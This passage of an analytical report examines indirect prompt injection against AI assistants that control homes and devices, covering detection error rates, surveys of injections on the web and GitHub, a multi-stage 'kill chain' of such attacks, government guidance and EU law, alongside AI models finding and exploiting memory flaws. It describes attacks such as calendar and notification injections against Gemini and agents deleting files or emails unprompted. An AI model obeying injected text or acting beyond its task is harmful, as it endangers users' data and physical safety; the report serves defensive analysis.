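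Nakibly and Babo used two language models in sequence to search GitHub for hidden attacks, then removed text that came from the projects' own templates. The models had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but human reviewers found that only 32 (3%) were. Another 101 were messages from projects to their own agents, written as commands.

Whether an operator should block automatically depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If the assistant declines to unlock a door and asks the user to do it in the lock's app, 1,000 mistakes in a million sessions may be acceptable, since someone who uses the assistant five times a day would encounter one about every 200 days. Suspending the user's account on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

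The false-alarm rate per action also has to be low, because a session can contain many actions. According to figures mbgsec quotes, the fast first stage of Anthropic's action classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 cases from real traffic. Adding a slower second stage cut this rate to 0.4%, but raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% for 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its task, and from 1.8% to 5.7% for artificial examples of data theft. If each case is one action and errors are independent, a session of 20 actions would still have about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.4% rate.

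Human reviewers can't handle the alerts in the hypothetical example either. At five minutes per alert, they would need about 84 hours to find 9 or 10 attacks, and people who see a hundred false alerts for every real one are likely to become careless. The operator could send them only the sessions that a second detector also flags. Suppose the second detector checks behaviour, catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. If the two detectors' errors are independent, reviewers would get about 8 genuine alerts and 10 false ones, but would miss two more attacks. Real detectors would probably do worse, since an unusual but legitimate session may trigger both.

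Relying on users to catch dangerous commands is not promising. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%. The study gives no reason to consider approval prompts a reliable way to detect such commands, though an analyst with a full log and time to read it should do better than a user facing a prompt.

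### What searches of the web have found

Several groups searched public text for injections in 2026. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, scanned 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 suspicious phrases, added results from two internet-scanning services, and checked the matches by hand or in groups. Google also searched for phrases first, then had Gemini classify the intent of each match and people review the results. It used monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive that was also Khodayari and colleagues' main source. Two security companies, Palo Alto Networks (in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*) and Forcepoint (in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*), reported injections from their own monitoring. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for text that people can't see.

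| Search | Material | Found | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus scanning services | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Disrupting AI systems (8,894), protecting data (4,093), detecting bots (3,096), promotion and reviews (1,521) |
| Google | 2–3 billion pages a month | No total published | Pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search ranking, keeping AI away; a few cases of data theft and file deletion |
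| Unit 42 | Company monitoring data | 12 cases described, no total | Irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%), passing AI content checks (9.5%) |
| Forcepoint | Live websites | 10 injections | Fraud, destroying data, stealing access keys, overloading AI |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items | 43 attacks | Stealing secrets (19), using the agent for a side job (16) |

In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections on about 8 pages per million, and many of those told a model to do something silly, such as return random numbers. Only 157 tried to make a system run a destructive command, and 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions. These counts support a milder description than the one in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for agents. On GitHub,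 where agents often hold access tokens, attacks were rarer, at one in 3.3 million items, but more purposeful. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied the project first.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it did not publish the underlying counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the increase was in the dozens or the thousands. Unit 42 also reports percentages without counts.

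Phrase searches also produce many false matches, because people write about prompt injection more often than they attempt it. About half of Khodayari and colleagues' matches were real. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list of phrases on GitHub, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false. Unit 42's article is also a likely false match, because it opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow its examples.

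These searches miss attacks in unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text, but 37.8% of the injections in Unit 42's data were visible. More importantly for device assistants, none of the searches covered private emails, calendar invitations or phone notifications, the routes that worked against Gemini. Only the companies that run those services could measure injections there.

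Finding hostile text doesn't show that it worked. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get the ad past an AI reviewer, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a review system in use.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents and kept the 199 that they could verify and that fitted their criteria. Of these, 72 caused harm in the real world, including only 2 prompt injections. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker, and the agent did harm by, for example, deleting the wrong files. By contrast, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. Real prompt injections may be underreported, because thieves have good reason to hide them, whereas a company will notice if an agent deletes its database.

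No malicious takeover of a physical device through an AI assistant appears to have been publicly confirmed outside research. The catalogue sorts incidents into ten settings, none of them for homes or physical devices. There is also no evidence that anyone used either of the Gemini attacks outside research. This is only limited reassurance, because a householder who finds the heating unexpectedly on will probably blame a faulty thermostat or another member of the family, and has no log that would indicate an attack.

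Incident databases can also overstate harm. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android*, an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classifies Yair's demonstration as an "AI Incident", although Google had fixed the flaw and the entry lists only possible harms. An AI system generated the label, and the site warns that its contents are not the OECD's official view. News reports are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, and their sources contradicted 2 more. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

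### After an attack

Whoever discovers an attack should save a copy of the log first, because deleting the invitation or clearing saved memory also destroys evidence. Disconnecting the assistant from the home, mail and other services then stops further tool calls. If the assistant has leaked passwords or access tokens, the user must also cancel them with the services that issued them, since an attacker can use them without the assistant.

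The user has to delete the hostile text from every place where the assistant could read it again. That includes the original message, the current conversation, saved memory and any scheduled tasks, such as the one Yair planted to read messages every day. If the log records what was in the context when the assistant saved each memory entry, the user can delete only the suspicious entries. Without that record, clearing all saved memory is safer, though the user loses the useful entries too.

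Some actions are easy to reverse, such as turning on a boiler or deleting a calendar event. Nobody can take back a video stream or an email once someone has seen it. Automatic reversal can be dangerous with physical devices, so a person should check the device before undoing anything. For example, relocking a door might shut out a child who has just stepped outside.

The operator also has to protect other users. The quick rule changes that Gavish describes at Google can include blocking a particular text pattern. Such blocks should work well against copied attacks, which seem to be common, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data. An attacker can still get past a block by rewriting the text.

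A log that supports this monitoring would contain the user's appointments and messages and show when the home is empty. It would also contain text from friends and colleagues who never agreed to be monitored. An operator could reduce the privacy risk by deleting full texts after a few weeks and keeping only senders, times and tool calls for longer. But an entry planted in the assistant's saved memory may do nothing for months, so the operator would need to keep the text that led to each entry for as long as the entry exists.

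If the operator uses a language model to search the logs, any hostile text in the logs also enters that model's context. Nakibly and Babo guarded against this by marking the boundaries of the suspicious text, removing imitations of those markers, and telling their classifiers never to follow instructions in it. Telling a model this can fail, so a model that reads logs should have no tools and return only a label.

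## What governments advise and require

Governments have mostly dealt with AI agents by publishing advice, which companies are not required to follow. In the European Union, two binding laws also affect assistants that control devices. The Digital Markets Act concerns competition, and the Cyber Resilience Act concerns the security of connected products.

### Joint advice from five countries

In spring 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies' central advice to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be reduced or dropped before handing it to an agent.

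The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.
- Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and relying on that answer for every later request.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that reach a goal in a harmful way, for example by disabling security updates to keep a server running. They also cover attackers who steer an agent through prompt injection.
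- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which can carry one agent's error or a tool's hostile instructions to the others.
- Accountability risks arise because long chains of decisions and very large logs make it hard to find out why something happened.

Context manipulation has no risk category of its own. The calendar attack on Gemini involved four kinds of risk: privilege, because the home agent had permission to open the window; behaviour, because the orchestrator followed a stranger's text; structural, because the text had travelled from one agent to another; and accountability, because the resulting command looked legitimate. An assessor who assigns each threat to only one category might fix the permissions but leave the path between the agents unchanged.

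The agencies illustrate the categories with invented scenarios and give no figures on how often such failures happen. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports a warning that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor. The guidance contains no survey to support this claim, though it may well be true.

### Heating and door locks in an office

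Suppose an employer's assistant reads the staff's email and calendars, and the employer also wants it to control the heating and the electronic door locks. The table applies the agencies' advice to the heating and the locks. The temperatures, hours and trial periods are only examples.

| Advice | Heating | Door locks |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the least access it needs | It may set rooms between 17 and 23 degrees during working hours | It has no command to unlock a door |
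| Give each agent its own identity | It has its own account on the heating system | It has no account on the lock system |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | The building manager approves anything outside the limits | Reception staff unlock doors themselves |
| Monitor the agent and protect the logs | The heating system keeps a log that the agent cannot edit | The lock system records and reports any attempt by the agent to connect |
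| Make actions reversible | A button restores the normal schedule | Relocking a door does not undo a theft |
| Deploy in stages | One meeting room for a month, then one floor | No trial |

On this analysis, the employer can reasonably let the assistant control the heating but not the locks. Heating control is acceptable only because of the limits, without which an attacker could run the heating all weekend or let the pipes freeze. A server room would need stricter limits or no access at all. The agencies recommend classifying individual actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is more useful here than rating "heating" as a whole.

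Some of the advice protects less against context manipulation than its length suggests. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, be listed in a trusted register, and prove its identity again before every privileged action. These measures stop an impostor from posing as the assistant, but they do not stop the real assistant from following instructions in a hostile email. For this reason, the logs look legitimate in the agencies' own scenario of a hijacked purchasing agent.

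Human approval is more useful, and the agencies say that designers or operators must decide which actions need it. If the agent decided, manipulated context could lead it to skip approval. For actions of moderate risk, however, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead of a person. If those agents run on the same model and read the same email, they may all make the same mistake.

The agencies also want an agent to stop and call a person when it is uncertain, and to fail safely. The safe state for a lock isn't obvious, because a locked door keeps out burglars but can trap people in a fire. Exits must therefore open from the inside whatever the assistant does.

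### The NCSC's rule of thumb and NIST's unfinished work

The NCSC, one of the co-authors, had given more specific advice on prompt injection in December 2025. In the post on why SQL injection is a poor guide to prompt injection, David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

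Visitors to the office may not unlock doors or change the heating, and neither may the assistant once it has read a visitor's email, whatever the email contains. It could still heat a room after reading a colleague's booking, since the colleague could have done that too. The assistant would refuse even an employee's request to warm the room for a client's meeting if it had read an invitation sent by the client. The employer could avoid this by having ordinary software copy the time and room number into the booking system, so that the assistant never reads the client's text.

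In the other recommendations, David C prioritises fixed limits on what the system can do over attempts to filter what it reads. Blocking known phrases is a weak defence, and buyers should be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine the injected text and the failures may give early warning.

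David C concludes that an LLM may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is intolerable. This is milder than a ban and leaves the judgement to whoever owns the risk. The joint guidance is firmer because it excludes sensitive tasks however well the defences work. Both lead to the same answer for the office locks.

David C considers the problem urgent because he fears that if developers now add language models to most applications without protecting them, the result could be a wave of attacks like those using SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

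For standards, the agencies refer readers to two finished NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and the guidance on zero trust architecture, which means verifying every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Neither was written for LLM agents. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, also finished, covers indirect prompt injection but doesn't set requirements. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper that proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents. An employer can't certify an office assistant against either of these documents, and the agencies describe the relevant standards as immature.

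### Opening Android to rival assistants

The European Commission was working to give more AI agents access to Android while the cyber agencies were advising organisations to limit what agents can reach. Under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), Google must let other developers use the functions of its operating system free of charge and as effectively as its own services do. *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains how this applies to AI assistants. The Commission opened the case on 27 January 2026 and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and many of the functions an assistant needs are available almost exclusively to Gemini.

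The decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may admit only assistants that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Google may set standards |
|---|---|---|
| Home button | Open when the user holds the button | No |
| Wake word | Listen for its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Stored app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and have agreed to share | Yes |
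| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, using the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Ambient data | Process live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks in other apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change phone settings | Yes |
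| System-level models | Use the AI models supplied with Android | No |
| Its own models | Install and run models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user isn't looking | No |

The important features for context manipulation are those that bring outside text into an assistant's context and those that let it act. The restricted list covers all three action features but not live screen content, which can include messages from strangers. An assistant that never met Google's standards could therefore still read a hostile message and repeat a false claim from it to the user, but it couldn't use the action features to send a reply or operate another app.

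The restrictions apply only to the Android features. An assistant that controls a boiler through its own online service would need none of these five features, so the scheme would not check the assistant before it turned the boiler on. Campaigners had home automation in mind, among other uses. Open Home Foundation's *A big win for Android interoperability* welcomes the prospect of controlling a home with another assistant's wake word while keeping Gemini for other purposes. The decision forbids Google to reserve the features for the user's default assistant.

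Google must meet these deadlines:

- By 1 February 2027, it publishes draft standards for comment.
- By 1 May 2027, it publishes the final standards and begins accepting applications, each of which must be assessed within four weeks.
- By 1 August 2027 at the latest, it provides the features, as part of Android 18.
- By 1 August 2028, it lets several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time, as part of Android 19.

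### Who decides whether an assistant is safe

Google writes the standards, which must be objective and the same for everyone, and it may not add commercial conditions. Google and independent bodies will certify assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) examines the Commission's measures and finds that Google also approves the independent bodies, can revoke certifications, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

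One permitted condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Wolters Kluwer points out that the Commission cannot test this the way it can test whether a software interface works. Google could make the condition measurable by setting a maximum attack success rate, but it would then be choosing the test its competitors have to pass. A certificate could also go out of date quickly, since developers replace their models every few months.

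The restricted list was not in the Commission's April draft. Wolters Kluwer regards it as a retreat from the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, which held that a gatekeeper (a company large enough for the DMA's special duties) can't choose who benefits from access. The Commission also interpreted the DMA's exception for the "integrity" of an operating system narrowly there, and rejected security in general as a justification. Wolters Kluwer thinks the more likely explanation for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the headphones, watches and other connected devices in the Apple case, which would mean it has accepted part of Google's argument.

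### Google's objection and the Commission's answer

Google wants more control than the decision gives it. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, it argues that phone makers already vet the assistants that get deep access to Android, and that the decision removes this safeguard. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run Android's security and privacy work at Google, make the case in more detail in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They name indirect prompt injection as a way to turn an insecure agent against its user.

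They have three main complaints about the measures. Ambient data is not on the restricted list, so any app could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen. Users must also be able to bypass the standards and give even screen automation to an uncertified app, which a scammer could talk them into doing. And independent bodies could certify an assistant "without any oversight" by Google or the phone makers.

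The last complaint is hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures, under which Google approves those bodies and can suspend or revoke what they certify. The complaint about ambient data is stronger, but Kleidermacher and Liderman call the access "hidden", while the Commission promises the same conditions for user consent and awareness as apply to Google. The Commission's public summary doesn't mention a bypass, but it says users can always consent to any of the features for assistants they choose to install, which may amount to one.

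Most of the figures in Google's post concern scam calls, phishing and deepfakes, and none measures attacks on assistants. Twelve outside experts signed the post, including several from testing and certification companies that could gain work from a certification scheme. These limits and interests don't disprove the risk. However, Yair's notification attack worked on Gemini, which Google built and controls, so keeping rivals out would not have prevented it. The attack supports holding every assistant, including Gemini, to the same standards more than it supports letting one company decide who may compete.

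The Commission answers that the DMA already allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system, that the EU's privacy and product-security laws still apply, and that users choose which assistants to trust and what to trust them with. The last point is the weakest, because a user who lets an assistant operate other apps is trusting its developer, but can't know which strangers will later put text in the assistant's context.

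Digital Policy Alert records that Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26). Such an action doesn't by itself suspend a decision. According to CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up*, Google's request for interim measures concerns a separate order to share search data. Google therefore still has to prepare the Android changes while it contests them. Orru (2026), in *Google geht gegen EU-Anforderungen zu Android-KI-Zugang vor*, gives the maximum fine for breaking the DMA as 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

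### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Commission relies partly on the Cyber Resilience Act to keep the newly opened features safe. The Act covers products with digital elements, including phones, operating systems and smart thermostats. Kleidermacher and Liderman summarise it as requiring security by design and by default, and care that third-party components don't weaken a product. They quote the testing company DEKRA, which sees a direct conflict between the two laws because the DMA opens powerful functions to outside agents while the Act tries to minimise a device's exposure. The restricted list reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it.

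The text adopted in 2024 requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks, take the results into account from planning through maintenance, and keep the assessment up to date. The assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use. A company that advertises its thermostat as working with AI assistants can hardly claim that a valid but unwanted command from a manipulated assistant was unforeseeable. It could enforce a temperature range in the thermostat itself, where no text in an assistant's context can change it. Under the 2024 text, most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027.

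The reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month after the fuller notification.

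The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, so whether a successful attack must be reported depends on the Act's definitions. A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An assistant's tendency to follow instructions in text written by strangers is at least a susceptibility, so a criminal's use of it to open someone's window would probably be reportable. The research attacks on Gemini would not be, because the researchers weren't malicious and used their own accounts and devices.

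It is less clear who would have to report. The thermostat or window motor carried out a valid command, so the weakness lies in the assistant. Its developer has duties under the Act if the assistant is part of a product, or is a remote service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A chatbot that people use only through a website may not be covered. The 14-day deadline is also hard to apply, because it assumes a remedy exists. A developer can block one hostile text within hours, but the Act doesn't specify whether the next text that works counts as a new vulnerability or the old one. Many cases may never be reported, because a manufacturer without a record of the assistant's context will seldom have reliable evidence of an attack.

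## What the cases share and how far the risk has moved from memory corruption

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting deadlines suit flaws that a manufacturer can find and fix. Few of the cases so far appear to involve such a flaw. The table compares seven of the cases.

| Case | Entry point | Permissions | Who assessed it | Measure | Main defence | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
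| Gemini, calendar attack | Invitation title | Home devices, other apps | Outside researchers | TARA: up to critical | Isolated agents | The instruction waited for the next turn |
| Gemini, notification attack | Text of a message | The same, plus saved memory and scheduled tasks | An outside researcher | None | Classifiers and confirmation | The user said yes to a different question |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Email | Work email and documents | Microsoft and NIST | CVSS: 9.3 and 7.5 | A fix on Microsoft's servers | Data could leave without a click |
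| Copilot Actions on Windows | Documents, app interfaces | Six personal folders, shared apps | Microsoft, then the PC's administrator | None | A separate account | Files in permitted folders stay exposed |
| OpenClaw | Email, messages, add-ons | Up to everything the user can do | The person who installs it | None | An optional container | Deleted over 200 emails with no attacker involved |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Web pages, emails, files | Browser, desktop, code | The developers, partly with outside tests | Attack success rate | Training, plus added safeguards | Some attacks still succeed |
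| CaMeL | Anything a tool returns | The tools in the plan | Researchers | Attack success and task completion | A plan fixed in advance | Data became instructions between agents |

In every attack, the assistant used permissions that someone had given it on purpose. Many of the defences failed because they covered one place and the hostile text took effect in another. Google's early block covered only a single turn of the conversation, its later link check covered an address but not where the address redirected, and CaMeL tracked untrusted text inside each agent but not between them. An assessor can look for such gaps by asking what happens to each rule one turn later, in the next agent or in the next app.

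The measures differ so much that nobody can combine them. An estimate of expected harm needs three quantities:

expected harm = hostile texts read × share obeyed × harm per success

The Gemini study rated the harm from attacks, OpenAI and Anthropic measured how often hostile instructions were obeyed, and the searches of the web counted hostile texts in public places. No case provides all three measures for the same assistant. How much an assistant has been assessed also has little to do with how much it is permitted to do. Copilot's mailbox flaw received two official scores, while a person who gives OpenClaw control of a computer may have no score or success rate to consult.

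### An untested belief

Nassi and colleagues believe that, as of early 2025, LLM-powered applications were more susceptible to promptware than to memory-safety attacks such as buffer overflows. They hoped their work would change industry opinion, as a remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee did for connected cars in 2015.

The study doesn't test this belief. All its attacks are injections, and the researchers don't report looking for a memory-corruption flaw in Gemini for comparison. "Susceptible" could also mean several things, including easier to attack and more often attacked. The researchers have a fairly good case for easier to attack, since they needed only an invitation in plain English. They have no evidence of more frequent attacks, because nobody is known to have used theirs maliciously.

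The belief is also limited to applications built on LLMs. Such an application could be easier to attack through its context than through its code, even if the phone it runs on is as exposed to memory corruption as before. Statistics about phones and operating systems therefore can't settle whether the belief is true, but they can test a broader conclusion that a reader might draw from it, that the danger has moved from memory corruption to promptware.

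### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Nassi and colleagues argue that prompt injection has become the first step in longer attacks. They describe these attacks with a "kill chain", a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to divide network intrusions into stages that defenders can interrupt. They apply a seven-stage version to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below adds up the entries in their table of cases, and the Zoom column follows their account of that attack in the online magazine Lawfare.

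| Stage | What happens | Zoom attack on Gemini | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context | Invitation title | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would otherwise refuse | Delayed tool invocation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out what it can reach | Not shown | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays where later sessions can read it | The invitation stays in the calendar | 17 |
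| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | Not shown | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches another agent, app, user or device | Gemini opens Zoom | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | Zoom streams the user's video | 36 |

In a conventional intrusion, attackers study their target before they break in, but here they can do so after the injected text arrives, by using it to make the model list its own files and tools. They can also skip or merge stages.

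Command and control is rare because it requires both persistence and an assistant that fetches text from the internet. In October 2024, Rehberger planted entries in ChatGPT's saved memory that made it repeatedly check a GitHub page for new instructions. In January 2026, the security company Varonis showed that Microsoft Copilot could keep collecting new prompts from an attacker's server during a session. In both cases, the attacker could change the goal after the injection succeeded.

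### How many attacks cross four stages

According to the paper's abstract, at least 21 attacks cross four or more stages, but the introduction gives at least 15. The paper's own breakdown by period supports neither figure exactly:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025–January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
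| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

Thirteen attacks have four stages and nine have five, for a total of 22, which matches the individual entries. The figure of 15 in the introduction matches the latest period alone. The figure of 21 may come from a passage that counts two five-stage attacks in 2024 instead of three. Both statements say "at least", so neither is strictly false.

The definition of a stage affects the total more than this slip does. EchoLeak reaches four stages partly because the hostile email stays in the victim's mailbox, which Brodt and colleagues count as persistence. But most indirect injections sit somewhere until an assistant reads them. CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub Copilot, used hostile content in a code repository, yet the table lists no persistence for it. If text that only waits in an email, document or calendar did not count, five attacks would fall below four stages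 and the total would be 17.

The privilege escalation entries are also generous. The EchoLeak entry notes that Copilot automatically mixes retrieved material into its context, which explains how the text entered the context but not how it overcame a refusal.

### How the cases were chosen

Brodt and colleagues call their cases "prominent" and "popular", but those words don't explain how they chose them. Prominent attacks are probably more elaborate than average, since a researcher gets more attention for a worm than for a chatbot that recommends the wrong product. The sample also depends heavily on a few people. Rehberger's work accounts for 12 of the 36 cases, and Nassi co-wrote the papers behind another three, all of which reach five stages.

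The cases give only weak support to the claim that attacks have grown steadily longer. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the latest period. At the 2024 rate, the latest period would have had about 12 such attacks, so the increase amounts to about three. The 2023 figure is based on only three cases. The maximum has remained at five stages since March 2024, when a worm that spread between email assistants reached that number.

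The review shows that researchers can combine several stages against products in public use. It can't show how often criminals do so, and the catalogue of agent incidents discussed earlier contained only two prompt injections that caused real harm.

The number of stages does not measure harm either. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. The table lists three stages for that attack and five for the Gemini attacks, which affected only the researchers' own accounts and appliances. Brodt and colleagues suggest that an application is at lower risk if it lacks persistence, routes to other systems and high-impact actions. That is reasonable for an application that lacks all three, but a high-impact action can cause harm without the other two.

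### Fewer memory flaws in Android

Google has made large gains against memory corruption over the same years. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities, the flaws that make memory corruption possible, fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The falling count matters because a share can also shrink when other flaws become more common.

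The main cause is that Google now writes much of Android's new low-level code in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could corrupt memory. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that using languages like Rust for new code quickly reduces risk across the whole codebase, even though the old code remains.

Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw in roughly 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. Even if the code contained nine more flaws that Google missed, the density would be 2 per million lines, or about one five-hundredth of the C and C++ figure.

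### Memory flaws that attackers still use

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. About 35% of them, or a little over 30, involved memory corruption. A type of flaw's share of the total is weak evidence of whether attackers want it. The total was 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so exploitation of zero-days shows no clear decline.

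The 35% covers many products besides Android, including Windows, browsers and network equipment, so it is not directly comparable with Android's 20%. It also includes only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Exploited browser flaws fell to less than 10% of the total, which Charrier and colleagues take as a sign that stronger browser protections are working. They add that attackers may have become better at hiding.

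Meanwhile, AI models have started to find memory flaws in large numbers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

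Most of the flaws they describe are memory flaws, but they looked for those on purpose. They say they did so because critical software uses languages prone to such flaws, years of auditing have left only difficult ones, software tools can confirm them, and the team knew the field. Their examples are therefore poor evidence of how common memory flaws are among all remaining flaws.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. That total includes flaws other than memory corruption. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found that 202 of the project's findings (0.8%) had a fix and that 9.8% had reached the software's maintainers. VulnCheck attributes the slow pace to the human work of checking and coordinating reports.

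Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the kill chain paper, is sceptical of the figures. In his Schneier on Security post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic withholds the details and rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He doubts Anthropic's claims more than the existence of the flaws, and he accepts that some are dangerous.

### Replacement or addition

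The evidence suggests that context manipulation has added to the risk from memory corruption rather than replaced it. Memory flaws in Android became rarer because Google changed how it writes code, not because attackers moved to something easier, and most of that decline came before assistants could operate phones. Attackers still used memory corruption in about a third of the zero-days counted in 2025, while confirmed harm from injections remains rare.

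Two attacks on Android show how the risks accumulate. In one of the 2025 zero-days, attackers who had already taken over part of the Chrome browser sent the operating system a malformed notification. When Android unpacked it, the system used memory it had already released, which let the attackers run their own code in a service with system-level privileges. Yair's attack on Gemini also arrived in a notification, but a well-formed one whose wording was harmful. A phone with an assistant needs both a fix to how Android unpacks notifications and a classifier that reads their wording, because each addresses only one of these attacks.

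The zero-day count may understate how common context manipulation is. Charrier and colleagues define a zero-day by the absence of a public patch at the time of the attack, and every flaw in their 2025 data has since received one. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in strangers' text has no patch, so it doesn't fit the definition. Their figures show that memory corruption persists, but not how it compares with injection.

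Nassi and colleagues may still be right about the assistant itself, since an outsider who wants to misuse Gemini's permissions would probably find it easier to send it text than to find an overflow in Google's code. For the household as a whole, however, the assistant adds one more way into devices that attackers could already get into by other means.

### What changes in a risk model

Context manipulation used to require far less skill than memory corruption, because anyone can write an invitation but a working memory exploit took an expert. AI models are narrowing that gap by making exploits easier to produce, so an assessor can no longer assume that a memory attack requires an expert. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview for a way to run code on another machine and had a complete exploit the next morning. In a test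 on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Access and cost still matter. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected partners, and the search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000 for a thousand runs.

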